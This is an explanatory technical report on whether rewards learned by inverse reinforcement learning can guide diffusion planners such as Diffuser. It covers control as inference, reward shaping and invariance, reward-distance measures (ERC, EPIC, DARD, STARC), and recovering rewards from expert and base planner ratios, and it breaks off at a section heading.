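# Can a reward learned from expert demonstrations steer a generative planner to optimal behaviour?

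## How does a reward learned from demonstrations steer a planner?

A diffusion planner is a generative model that produces plans much as an image generator produces pictures. It starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until a plausible trajectory is left. A reward function can steer this process if the sampler shifts the unfinished trajectory at every step in the direction that raises the reward, so that the finished plans tend towards what the reward favours. For many tasks nobody has written a reward function, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer one from an expert's recorded behaviour. A planner steered by this inferred reward takes its objective from examples. Whether it behaves optimally depends on both the inferred reward and how the planner uses it.

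### A ball in a maze

Researchers usually state such problems as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the next state (or the probability of each possible next state), a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

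In Maze2D, a standard benchmark, a ball rolls through a maze seen from above. The state is the ball's position and velocity, the action is the acceleration applied to it, and the reward is 1 at a goal location and 0 everywhere else. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The optimal policy has the highest expected return.

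Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and finds the optimal policy, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from expert behaviour and infers a reward that explains it. For example, if the records show an expert repeatedly rolling the ball to the bottom right corner, the task is to find a reward function that accounts for this. Ideally, this would be the true reward, which the learner never sees. The problem has no unique answer because many rewards fit the same behaviour, and a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour.

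### Planning by removing noise

*Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diffuser, the planner on which most later work builds. Earlier systems learned a model of the environment and then used a separate optimiser to plan with it. A powerful optimiser finds plans that exploit the learned model's errors. Diffuser combines the two steps, so that sampling from the model is nearly the same as planning.

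Diffuser treats a trajectory as a two-dimensional array in which each column holds the state and action at one time step. The array has 128 to 384 columns in the mazes and 32 in the locomotion tasks, where a simulated robot has to run. Diffuser generates all the columns together, so early actions in a plan can depend on where the plan ends.

Training needs no rewards. Each training step takes a recorded trajectory $\tau^0$, picks a noise level $i$ at random between 1 and $N$, and adds Gaussian noise of that strength to get $\tau^i$. A neural network then predicts the noise from $\tau^i$, and the loss is the squared error of the prediction. The network learns some physics, such as that balls do not pass through walls, but it also learns the behaviour in the recordings. If the recorded balls kept to the middle of the corridor, the generated ones will too.

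To plan, the trained network runs in the opposite direction:

1. Observe the current state $s$ and fill the array with pure noise, $\tau^N$.
2. From the network's noise prediction, compute the mean $\mu$ of a slightly cleaner array.
3. Shift that mean to $\mu + \alpha\,\Sigma^i\,\nabla J(\mu)$. Here $J$ is the guide, a function that predicts the return of a trajectory. $\Sigma^i$ is the covariance of the noise at this step, and $\alpha$ is the guidance scale.
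4. Draw the next array $\tau^{i-1}$ from a Gaussian with the shifted mean and covariance $\Sigma^i$.
5. Overwrite the first state in the array with $s$, so that the plan begins where the ball really is.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until no noise remains. The result is a plan.
7. Execute the plan's first action, observe the new state, and start again.

Step 5 borrows from image inpainting, where a model fills in the missing part of a picture around pixels that stay fixed. The same method can fix a goal. For Diffuser's well-known maze results, Janner and colleagues fixed both the start and the goal in the array, let the model fill in the route, and followed the sampled route unchanged. The scores ranged from 113.9 to 123.0 on a scale where 100 is a reference expert, but they are not evidence for reward guidance because no reward gradient was used. Evidence for reward guidance comes from the locomotion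 results, where Diffuser used the full procedure above and averaged 77.5, against 51.9 for behaviour cloning (supervised copying of the recorded actions) and 78.9 for the best of the other methods compared.

In those experiments, the guide came from a second network trained on the same trajectories and their rewards. IRL has to replace this network. The guidance scale also needed tuning. It was 0.1 for every task except one, which used 0.0001, and the authors had to lower it to 0.001 in another task when they shortened the plans to four steps.

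### Why the return's gradient?

The shift in step 3 could look like an engineering trick, but it has a derivation, known as control as inference. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives the standard account. Attach to each moment $t$ a yes-or-no variable $O_t$ that records whether the step was "optimal", and define its probability through the reward:

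$$p(O_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) = \exp(r(s_t, a_t)).$$

A probability cannot exceed 1, so the reward must be zero or negative. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that one can shift any bounded reward to satisfy this condition without changing the optimal policy. In the maze, the reward becomes 0 at the goal and −1 elsewhere.

The probability that every step of a trajectory is optimal is the product of these terms, which is $\exp(R(\tau))$, where $R(\tau)$ is the return. Bayes' rule then gives the distribution of trajectories, given that all their steps are optimal:

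$$p(\tau \mid O = 1) \;\propto\; p(\tau)\,\exp(R(\tau)).$$

The factor $p(\tau)$ is how likely the trajectory is under the base planner, that is, the diffusion planner before any steering. Taking logarithms and then gradients turns the product into a sum:

$$\nabla \log p(\tau \mid O = 1) = \nabla \log p(\tau) + \nabla R(\tau).$$

The denoising network supplies the first term on the right-hand side, and the guide supplies the second. The step is only approximate for partly noised trajectories, and Janner and colleagues rely on the probability of optimality being smooth enough for the approximation to hold.

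Suppose the maze has two routes, a short one with return −1 and a long one with return −3. The exponential favours the short route by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4. If the base planner produces the long route ten times as often, the guided planner still prefers the long one, by about 1.35 to 1. Doubling the guidance scale squares the factor to about 55, and the guided planner then prefers the short route by about 5.5 to 1. So even with a perfect reward and exact sampling, guidance yields a compromise between trajectories with high return and those common in the base planner's training data. Guidance at any scale cannot produce a trajectory to which the base planner gives zero probability.

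The base planner can partly get around that last limit by joining parts of trajectories it was trained on. Janner and colleagues trained Diffuser only on straight trajectories, and it generated V-shaped ones by switching from one line to another where they crossed.

The derivation is clean when the environment is deterministic. When outcomes are random, Levine shows that it values an action by the logarithm of the average exponential of its outcomes' values, instead of by their average. One very good outcome can dominate this quantity, so the resulting behaviour seeks risk. For example, an action that leads to a value of 0 with probability 0.1 and to −10 otherwise has an average value of −9, but the formula scores it at about −2.3, above a safe action worth −3. Levine corrects this with a variational approximation. The problem does not arise for Janner and colleagues, whose planning problem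 has deterministic dynamics.

The same formula, which gives expert-like trajectories from the base planner and the return, can also be used for IRL. In that case the base planner and the expert's trajectories are known, and one tries to solve for the return.

This report follows Levine's convention, in which a higher $r$ is better and the exponent is positive. *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2023) instead prints the exponent with a minus sign, $\exp(-r)$, and takes rewards to be non-negative. Read literally, this means that a higher reward marks a worse step. However, the paper's learned reward tends to peak at the expert's goal, and its planner moves up the reward's gradient, which is consistent with a positive exponent.

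### Diffusion planners in 2025 and 2026

*Diffusion Model for Planning* (Ubukata, Li and Tei, 2024) identifies Diffuser as the first paper in a line of research that has grown quickly since 2023. By October 2025, diffusion models were being used for much more than planning. *Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) sorts the uses into six roles, including policies, environment simulators and reward models, and still presents Diffuser as the representative planner. Autonomous driving has become a major application. *KnowDiffuser* (2026) describes diffusion as a leading paradigm for generating driving trajectories, and lists slow sampling and the need for hand-made guidance among its weaknesses. According to *G2DP* (2026), most such planners take their guidance from sparse geometric constraints; it proposes a dense cost map whose gradient is applied at each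 sampling step. In both cases, engineers design the guidance rather than learning it from expert demonstrations.

Lu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, trained and evaluated more than 6,000 diffusion models and found that sampling plans without guidance and then selecting among them can beat guided sampling. Selection needs a score that ranks finished plans correctly, while gradient guidance needs a score whose gradient points the right way at every stage of denoising, which seems much harder to achieve. A learned reward might therefore be good enough for selection even if it is too rough for guidance.

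### What "only expert data" means

A learner with only expert data has demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions, and the information that an expert produced them. The data includes no rewards, rankings, or preferences between pairs of demonstrations.

A guided planner needs more than expert demonstrations, because the guide needs a base planner to steer. The base planner learns from a second set of trajectories, which can be aimless and unlabelled but have to cover the environment. In the simplest maze in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Generative Planning Models in Trajectory Space* (Oliveira, 2024), a master's thesis at University College London, the base planner learned from 1,566 trajectories without rewards, each 300 steps long, and the guide learned from nine expert trajectories of the same length. "Only expert data" therefore describes the source of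 information about the goal. Information about how the ball moves comes mostly from the larger set.

Methods differ in how much expert data they need. Nuti and colleagues train two diffusion planners, one on base trajectories and one on expert trajectories, and then fit a function whose gradient matches the difference between their outputs. This requires enough expert data to train a whole generative model. Oliveira uses a single base planner and adjusts the reward that guides it until the guided plans resemble the demonstrations.

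They also differ in whether the learner must act in the environment. The classical approach, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), alternates between improving a reward and finding a policy for it, and finding the policy usually requires the environment or a simulator. Two adversarial methods often used as baselines, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) and adversarial IRL (AIRL), usually require one too. Both train a policy against a classifier that distinguishes the policy's behaviour from the expert's, and AIRL derives a reward from that classifier.

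| Method | From the expert | Other trajectories | Environment during learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser, Janner and colleagues | nothing required | yes, with rewards | no |
| Two planners compared, Nuti and colleagues | enough to train a planner | yes, unlabelled | no |
| One planner with a fitted guide, Oliveira | a few demonstrations | yes, unlabelled | no |
| GAIL and AIRL | demonstrations | none | yes |
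| Behaviour cloning | demonstrations | none | no |

The last column covers only learning, and measuring how well the result performs still requires running it. An experimenter who tries several guidance scales and keeps the one with the best score has also used the true reward, even if the guide was trained without it.

### Reward, steering, behaviour

The planner generates a plan, takes the first action in the real environment, and then plans again from wherever the ball has ended up. The path the ball actually takes is called a rollout. It can differ greatly from a plan, because a plan includes the base planner's mistakes about the environment and may run straight through a wall, which no rollout can do. Oliveira found that plans became markedly worse than rollouts after the first 10 to 20 steps, and therefore compared only the first ten steps of each plan with the expert's.

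Asking whether the learned reward works can therefore mean several things. One is whether it agrees with the true reward about which trajectories are better. Researchers test this by comparing the two functions directly, which doesn't require a planner. For instance, they measure the correlation between the returns that the two functions assign to the same trajectories.

A reward can describe the task perfectly and still be useless for steering a planner. In the maze, the true reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Used as a raw guide, it gives no indication of how to change a half-finished plan that misses the goal. Smoother rewards have other problems. *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (2025) describes how setting the guidance scale involves a trade-off between following the guide closely and keeping the trajectory realistic. Plans also get stuck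 in local optima, where every small change looks worse even though a quite different route would be better.

The third property is that the executed behaviour is optimal, meaning that the rollouts collect as much true return as any policy could. Neither of the other two properties guarantees this, and behaviour can be good without them. Suppose the learned reward is high for moving fast along one corridor, which happens to end at the goal. Rollouts in that maze will earn high returns. If the goal moves to another corridor, the same reward will send the ball to the wrong place, whereas a reward for reaching the goal would still work. High returns in the maze where the demonstrations were recorded are therefore weak evidence that the learned reward is right.

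An experimenter running a benchmark knows the true reward and can check all of this. Someone who has only the demonstrations must instead rely on whatever theoretical guarantees exist for the rewards that fit them.

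## When does a learned reward count as the true one?

A learned reward can be numerically far from the true one and still be right. Multiplying the true reward by 1,000, for example, doesn't change how it ranks policies. Two rewards can also be numerically close but favour opposite behaviour. If one gives 0.001 at the goal and the other gives −0.001, they never differ by more than 0.002, yet the best policy for the first rolls the ball to the goal and the best policy for the second keeps it away. For these reasons, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, reject the L2 distance, the ordinary numerical distance between rewards.

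A learned reward should be judged by the behaviour it produces, which depends on how the reward is used. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) therefore varies its measure of error with the application. Guiding a planner is a demanding application.

### Changes that keep the optimal policy

Adding the same constant to the reward at every step raises every return equally if all episodes have the same length. If their lengths vary, it can change which behaviour is optimal. Suppose the ball receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the goal, where the episode ends. Adding 2 makes the reward +1 per step, so the ball now maximises its return by never reaching the goal.

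Multiplying the reward by a positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the best policy stays the best.

Potential shaping is less obvious. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that one can choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and replace the reward $r$ by

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

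where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ the discount factor. If $\Phi$ is minus the distance to the goal, the extra term pays the ball for approaching and charges it for retreating. Along a trajectory of $T$ steps the extra terms cancel in pairs, and *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives what remains:

$$R'(\tau) = R(\tau) + \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

No policy can influence the starting state $s_0$, and the other term goes to zero as the trajectory gets longer, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Rewarding a ball for approaching its goal without penalising it for moving away does not fit the formula, and the ball could collect reward forever by rolling back and forth. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known "bugs" in hand-shaped rewards to terms that do not come from a potential.

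They also proved the converse, that without further knowledge of the environment, shaping and positive scaling are the only changes certain to preserve the optimal policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that when episodes end, the leftover term must not depend on the actions. The usual way to ensure this is to set the potential to zero in every terminal state. According to *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023), the guarantee fails when training cuts episodes off at a finite length, because they can then stop in states with any potential.

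Knowing the environment permits more changes to the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes one called S′-redistribution. If an action can lead to several next states, one can raise the reward for some outcomes and lower it for others, as long as the action's average reward stays the same. Rewards for impossible transitions can take any value. In a deterministic maze, where each action has only one outcome, redistribution can change only these rewards.

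The same authors give an exact description of all the changes that preserve the set of optimal policies in a given environment. Choose any function $\Psi$ of the state as the new optimal value, and then choose any new reward $r_2$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_2(s,a,S') + \gamma\,\Psi(S')\right] \le \Psi(s),$$

with equality exactly when $a$ was optimal under the old reward. The expectation is over the next state $S'$. Optimal actions stay optimal, but every other action can fall short by any amount above zero. A disastrous action under the true reward may be only slightly worse than the best one under the learned reward.

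### Effects on a guided planner

With exact guidance, a planner samples trajectories in proportion to $p(\tau)\exp(R(\tau))$. How often it samples one trajectory relative to another depends on the difference between their returns, so a change to the reward that preserves the ranking of policies may still alter the plans.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues analyse the same exponential in a different setting, where a person compares two trajectories and picks each with probability proportional to the exponential of its return. With unlimited comparisons, these choices determine the reward up to potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state and any change to transitions the agent can never reach. Scaling and redistribution alter the choices, and they alter a guided planner's behaviour for the same reason.

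Scaling the reward has the same effect as changing the guidance scale, and either can change which of two routes the planner favours. An experimenter can compensate for a badly scaled reward by tuning the guidance scale, but needs some way to tell which setting is right.

Redistributing reward matters when outcomes are random. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes, each with reward 0, and the rewards are changed to +2 and −2. The average reward is still 0, but the average of the exponentials rises from 1 to 3.76, the same as for a guaranteed reward of about 1.32. The planner now favours this action over one with a guaranteed reward of 1.

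Shaping affects the planner's choice through the plan's last state. The planner fixes the first state, so $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for all its plans, but the last state is usually free, so $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ can differ between plans. With a discount factor of 0.99, the potential at the end of a 32-step plan has a weight of 0.72, compared with 0.02 for a 384-step plan. This can help, because a shaped maze reward pulls the plan's last state towards the goal even when the plan doesn't reach it.

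| Change to the reward | Ranking of all policies | Plans from exact guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Constant added, fixed length | same | same |
| Positive scaling | same | different |
| Potential shaping, zero at terminal states | same | same only if the potential at the plan's end is fixed |
| Redistribution, random outcomes | same | different |
| Redistribution, deterministic environment | same | same if the base planner never generates impossible transitions |
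| Other changes that keep the optimal policy | can differ | can differ |

Real base planners generate moves through walls, so the rewards for those moves affect the plans, even though those rewards make no difference to any policy in the real maze.

### Same optimum, same ranking or same task elsewhere

The weakest standard for a learned reward is that it has the same optimal policy as the true one. Suppose the ball can go to three corners, A, B and C, with true returns of 3, 2 and 0. A learned reward that swaps the values of B and C meets this standard because it still ranks A highest. If the base planner visits the corners equally often, guiding it with the true reward gives an average true return of 2.64, and guiding it with the swapped reward gives 2.19. The entire loss comes from swapping B and C, which a perfect optimiser would never choose but the guided planner sometimes does.

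A stricter standard requires the two rewards to rank all policies in the same order. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues cite a proof that this happens in a given environment exactly when the rewards differ by some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and redistribution. This standard suits learners that may not reach the optimum, but it is still not enough for guidance. A reward one tenth the size of the true one ranks all policies correctly, yet at the same guidance scale the average in the three-corner example falls to 1.82, which is worse than with the reward that swaps B and C.

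Under the strictest standard, a learned reward must still specify the same task when the environment changes. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, use the three-way choice to show that if A becomes unreachable, an agent with the swapped reward goes to C, the worst of the three. They call two rewards equivalent if the rewards differ only by positive scaling and potential shaping, because such rewards have the same optimal policies under any transition rule.

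Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that redistribution can give an action any average reward in a new environment wherever the transitions differ from the old ones. A method that cannot rule out redistribution therefore learns almost nothing about those parts of the new environment. This result applies only to rewards that vary with the next state, because redistribution cannot change a reward that depends only on the current state and action.

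*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) arranges its error measures similarly. Its weakest measure compares only how well the best actions perform, and its strongest compares the whole reward.

### Correlating returns

Researchers usually want a degree of agreement as well as a yes or no. The episode return correlation (ERC) distance compares two rewards through the returns they assign to the same trajectories. Gleave and colleagues define it as

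$$D_{\mathrm{ERC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},$$

where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of returns. Rearranging gives $\rho = 1 - 2D^2$. A distance of 0 means perfect correlation, and 1 means perfect negative correlation. Zero correlation gives 0.707, so a distance of 0.7 is about what an unrelated reward would get, even though it looks like a partial success on a scale that ends at 1. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, and a distance of 0.3 to one of 0.82.

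The ERC distance does not change if one multiplies either reward by a positive number or adds a constant to its returns. It does depend on which trajectories the experimenter samples, and it can change under potential shaping. Three states in a row are enough to show this. A ball starts at the left state L or the middle state M and tries to reach the goal G, where the episode ends. At each step it moves right or waits, and either costs 1. There is no discounting. Consider four equally likely runs:

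1. L, M, G, with return −2
2. L, L, M, G, with return −3
3. M, G, with return −1
4. M, M, G, with return −2

Shaping the reward with a potential that is 0 at the goal subtracts the potential of a run's starting state from its return.

| $\Phi(L)$ | $\Phi(M)$ | Shaped returns of runs 1 to 4 | Correlation with original | ERC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2, −3, −1, −2 | 1 | 0 |
| −2 | −1 | 0, −1, 0, −1 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
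| −3 | −1 | 1, 0, 0, −1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| −4 | −1 | 2, 1, 0, −1 | −0.32 | 0.81 |

Waiting once lowers the return by exactly 1 in every row, from either starting state, so the optimal policy is always to move right immediately. Yet the ERC distance ranges from 0 to more than it would be for unrelated rewards. If every run started at L, shaping would add the same amount to all the returns and the distance would stay at 0. Gleave and colleagues show that shaping has no effect on ERC when both the start and end states are fixed, but that with random starts it can push the distance between two rewards towards either extreme. In one of their tests, where a point moves along a line, the ERC distance was 0.56 between two rewards that differ only by shaping.

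Gleave and colleagues use episode return correlation (ERC) as a baseline and give no bound for it on regret, the true return lost by following the learned reward. Oliveira nevertheless uses ERC as a proxy for how close a learned guide is to the true reward. ERC suits planners in one respect, because both ERC and guidance use the returns of whole trajectories.

### Removing the shaping

Gleave and colleagues propose a different distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which cancels potential shaping before it computes a correlation. It first converts each reward to a standard form:

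$$C(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\left(m(s') - \bar m\right).$$

Here $m(s)$ is the average reward for leaving $s$, with the action and the next state drawn independently from chosen distributions, and $\bar m$ is the average of $m$ over states drawn from the same distribution as the next state. Raising the potential of $s$ lowers both the reward for this transition and $m(s)$, so subtracting $m(s)$ cancels the effect. The other terms cancel the effects of changing the potential of $s'$ or adding a constant to the reward. EPIC is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two converted rewards over a sample of transitions called the coverage distribution.

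EPIC needs no transition rule and remains unchanged under both shaping and positive scaling. Its bound on regret also holds in unseen environments. If $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are optimal for $r_A$ and $r_B$, and $\bar R_A$ is a policy's expected return under $r_A$, then

$$\bar R_A(\pi_A) - \bar R_A(\pi_B) \le \frac{16K\,\lVert r_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(r_A,r_B).$$

$K$ must be large enough that neither policy makes a transition more than $K$ times as often as it occurs in the coverage distribution. If the distribution omits a transition that one of the policies makes, no finite $K$ is large enough. With uniform coverage, $K$ is at most the number of states squared times the number of actions.

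In practice the bound is very loose. For three states and two actions, that limit on $K$ is 18. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards of 1 or −1, the right-hand side is about 2,880 times the distance. Returns cannot differ by more than 20 here, so the bound rules out nothing until the distance falls below about 0.007. It is useful mainly as proof that regret goes to zero as the distance does.

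Gleave and colleagues learned several rewards in a maze where a point moves around a wall to a goal. They then trained new policies on each reward and measured the true return, both in the same maze and in one with the wall moved. The mixed distribution below combines random and expert behaviour.

| Reward | EPIC, random coverage | EPIC, expert coverage | EPIC, mixed coverage | Return, same maze | Return, wall moved |
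|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The policies trained alongside the two AIRL rewards did well, scoring −5.43 and −5.05, but policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards did badly. For the state-and-action version, the mixed distance of 0.89 means a correlation of about −0.6 with the true reward, so the same training run produced a near-expert policy and a badly wrong reward.

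Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to make the distance measures fail. It is identical to the true reward except near a false goal, which gives a higher reward and which random and expert policies rarely visit. Its EPIC and ERC distances from the true reward were both almost zero when computed on expert trajectories, but policies trained on it scored about −30. A low distance measured only on the expert's demonstrations is therefore weak evidence that a reward is right, because a policy or planner following that reward may visit states the expert did not.

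### Taking the dynamics into account

EPIC's independent sampling of states creates a problem for learned rewards. It evaluates them on transitions that never occur, such as a robot teleporting across a room, where a neural network's output is arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, replace those transitions with more realistic ones in DARD, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance. Its converted reward is

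$$C_T(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') - m_T(s) + \gamma\left(m_T(s') - k(s,s')\right).$$

The term $m_T$ is the same kind of average as $m$, except that the next state comes from a transition model. The term $k(s,s')$ is the average reward for moving from a state the model predicts after $s$ to one it predicts after $s'$. The last step computes the same correlation distance as in EPIC. Like EPIC, DARD does not change under shaping and positive scaling, but it depends on the transition model as well as on the sampled actions and transitions.

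To show how EPIC and DARD differ, Wulfe and colleagues modified a correct reward to return random noise on impossible transitions. In a bouncing-balls task with random-action coverage, the modified reward's distance from the true one was 0.64 under EPIC and 0 under DARD. Policies trained on it scored 12.2, against 9.6 for the true reward, so the noise did no harm. In a robot-arm task, a reward learned from comparisons was slightly closer to the truth under EPIC than one fitted by regression (0.165 against 0.182), but its policies scored 32.8, against 82.3 for the regression reward. DARD ranked the two correctly.

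Wulfe and colleagues did not prove a regret bound for DARD. They also found that it works poorly when all nearby transitions have similar rewards, as with a smooth reward for distance to the goal, because small errors then dominate the comparison. This is a serious drawback for testing planners, since gradient guidance needs smoothly varying rewards.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues go further with STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances that also remove redistribution. One way to do this is to choose any fixed policy $\pi$, compute its value function $V^\pi$ under the reward, and convert the reward to

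$$c(r)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\right].$$

This is how much better or worse action $a$ is than what $\pi$ would do on average. STARC then divides the result by its overall size, measured by some norm $n$, and takes a distance $m$ between the two standardised rewards:

$$d(r_1,r_2) = m\left(\frac{c(r_1)}{n(c(r_1))},\,\frac{c(r_2)}{n(c(r_2))}\right).$$

A converted reward that is zero everywhere stays at zero. In a finite environment, the distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. The distance depends on the environment's transition rule, so a distance of zero in one maze doesn't guarantee a distance of zero in another.

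STARC's regret bounds run in both directions. Suppose $r_2$ rates policy $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$. Then the loss from switching from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$, measured by $r_1$, satisfies

$$\bar R_1(\pi_1) - \bar R_1(\pi_2) \le U\left(\max_\pi \bar R_1(\pi) - \min_\pi \bar R_1(\pi)\right)d(r_1,r_2),$$

where $U$ is a constant for the environment. There is also always a pair of policies whose loss is at least $L$ times the same product, for some positive constant $L$. A small STARC distance is thus both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

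EPIC has neither property in this form. Its bound measures regret relative to the magnitude of the rewards, which heavy shaping can inflate while the gap between the best and worst policies stays tiny. A regret that is small relative to that magnitude could therefore span the whole gap. DARD fails the lower bound in some environments because rewards on impossible transitions can still affect the DARD distance.

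The practical gain is smaller than the theoretical one. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable STARC distance. In a continuous robot-arm task, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues estimated STARC by sampling and got 0.90 for two rewards whose real distance is 0. The estimates still put the rewards in the expected order, with 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true one. This version of STARC runs up to 2, so its values cannot be compared with those of EPIC or ERC.

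### Low distance and good plans

All four distances discard the reward's scale, so a learned reward can score 0 and still be far too weak or too strong at a given guidance scale. The distances also compare reward values, whereas guidance uses gradients. Adding a ripple of $0.01\sin(1000x)$ to a reward would barely change any correlation, but it would change the gradient by up to 10.

Work in 2025 and 2026 has extended the distances without addressing either problem. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents EPIC, DARD and STARC as the main ones. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) adds SRRD, a distance for data that cover few of the possible transitions, with its own regret bound. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses a version of EPIC that applies to rewards that depend only on the state and reduces to the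 plain correlation formula. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) instead measures how similarly two rewards rank a set of trajectories. It aims for a reward aligned with the true one and treats whether that reward can train a policy as a separate question.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports that policies trained on repeatedly revised reward functions improved, even though each round's best reward did not move closer to a reference reward, as measured by EPIC distance. Across tasks, the rank correlation between this distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on one suite and +0.08 on the other, although it reached 0.4 in either direction on individual tasks.

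This is consistent with the regret bound, which allows that a reward far from the reference can produce good behaviour. The 1,024 transitions used in the measurements also came only from competent policies, the kind of narrow coverage that hid the false goal in the Mirage test. Even so, to find out how well a learned reward steers a planner, researchers will have to run the planner as well as measure the distance.

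## Can the reward be read off the difference between an expert planner and a base planner?

An exactly guided planner generates each trajectory with probability proportional to $p(\tau)\exp(R(\tau))$, the base planner's probability times the exponential of the return. If an expert behaves like such a planner, one can solve for the return instead. Write $p_B$ for the base planner's distribution over trajectories and $p_E$ for the expert's:

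$$p_E(\tau) = \frac{p_B(\tau)\,\exp(R(\tau))}{Z}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R(\tau) = \log\frac{p_E(\tau)}{p_B(\tau)} + \log Z.$$

$Z$ makes the expert's probabilities add up to 1. It is the same for every trajectory, so the log ratio of the expert's probability to the base planner's equals the return up to a constant. Guidance uses only the gradient, so the constant has no effect.

### Three trajectories

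Suppose the base planner can generate only three trajectories.

| Trajectory | Base | True return | Base × exp(return) | Expert | Log ratio | Log ratio + ln 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.263 | −0.642 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | ln 2 = 0.693 | 0.6 | 0.316 | 0.051 | 0.693 |
| C | 0.2 | ln 4 = 1.386 | 0.8 | 0.421 | 0.744 | 1.386 |

The fourth column adds up to 1.9, which is $Z$, and dividing each entry by $Z$ gives the expert's probabilities. A learner who sees only the base and expert columns can compute the log ratios and find that B's return is 0.693 above A's and C's is 0.693 above B's. The learner would need to know at least one true return to find the missing constant, ln 1.9, but steering doesn't require that constant.

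Recovering the reward requires the base planner's probabilities as well as the expert's. *Versatile Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Cumulative Rewards* (2021) starts from the common assumption that the reward is the logarithm of the expert's density minus a constant, which amounts to assuming that the base planner gives every trajectory the same probability. If that reward guides the base planner in the table, the three trajectories have probabilities 0.42, 0.31 and 0.27, so the planner generates the worst one most often. Dividing the expert's probability by the base planner's before taking the logarithm corrects for how often the base planner already generates each trajectory.

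The ratio also fixes the scale of the return. An expert's behaviour stays the same if every return doubles and the expert weighs returns half as strongly, so the log ratio gives the return in the units that reproduce the expert at a guidance scale of 1. A larger guidance scale strengthens the preference for high returns beyond the expert's.

If the base and expert data have the same distribution, the log ratio is 0 for every trajectory and the guide is flat. Partial overlap also limits the guide. When half of the base data comes from the expert, no trajectory can be more than twice as likely under the expert as under the base, so no log ratio can exceed ln 2. The guide is still correct for that base, which already behaves like the expert half the time, but it would be too weak for a base trained without the expert's data.

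The opposite problem arises when the base planner never does something the expert does, because no guide can restore the missing behaviour. Suppose we remove C from the base planner and rescale the probabilities of A and B to 0.625 and 0.375. Even with the true returns as the guide, the planner chooses A with probability 0.45 and B with probability 0.55. Its average return is 0.38, compared with 0.80 for the expert.

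A classifier can estimate the ratio without modelling either distribution. An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of base and expert trajectories will assign C a probability of 0.421/(0.421 + 0.2) = 0.678 of coming from the expert. The log odds are 0.744, the same as the log ratio in the table. *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters* (2020) uses this method for IRL, with one classifier for states and another for transitions. *Versatile Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Cumulative Rewards* builds its reward from a series of such estimates, on the grounds that a ratio is easier to estimate than a density.

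### An expert who decides step by step

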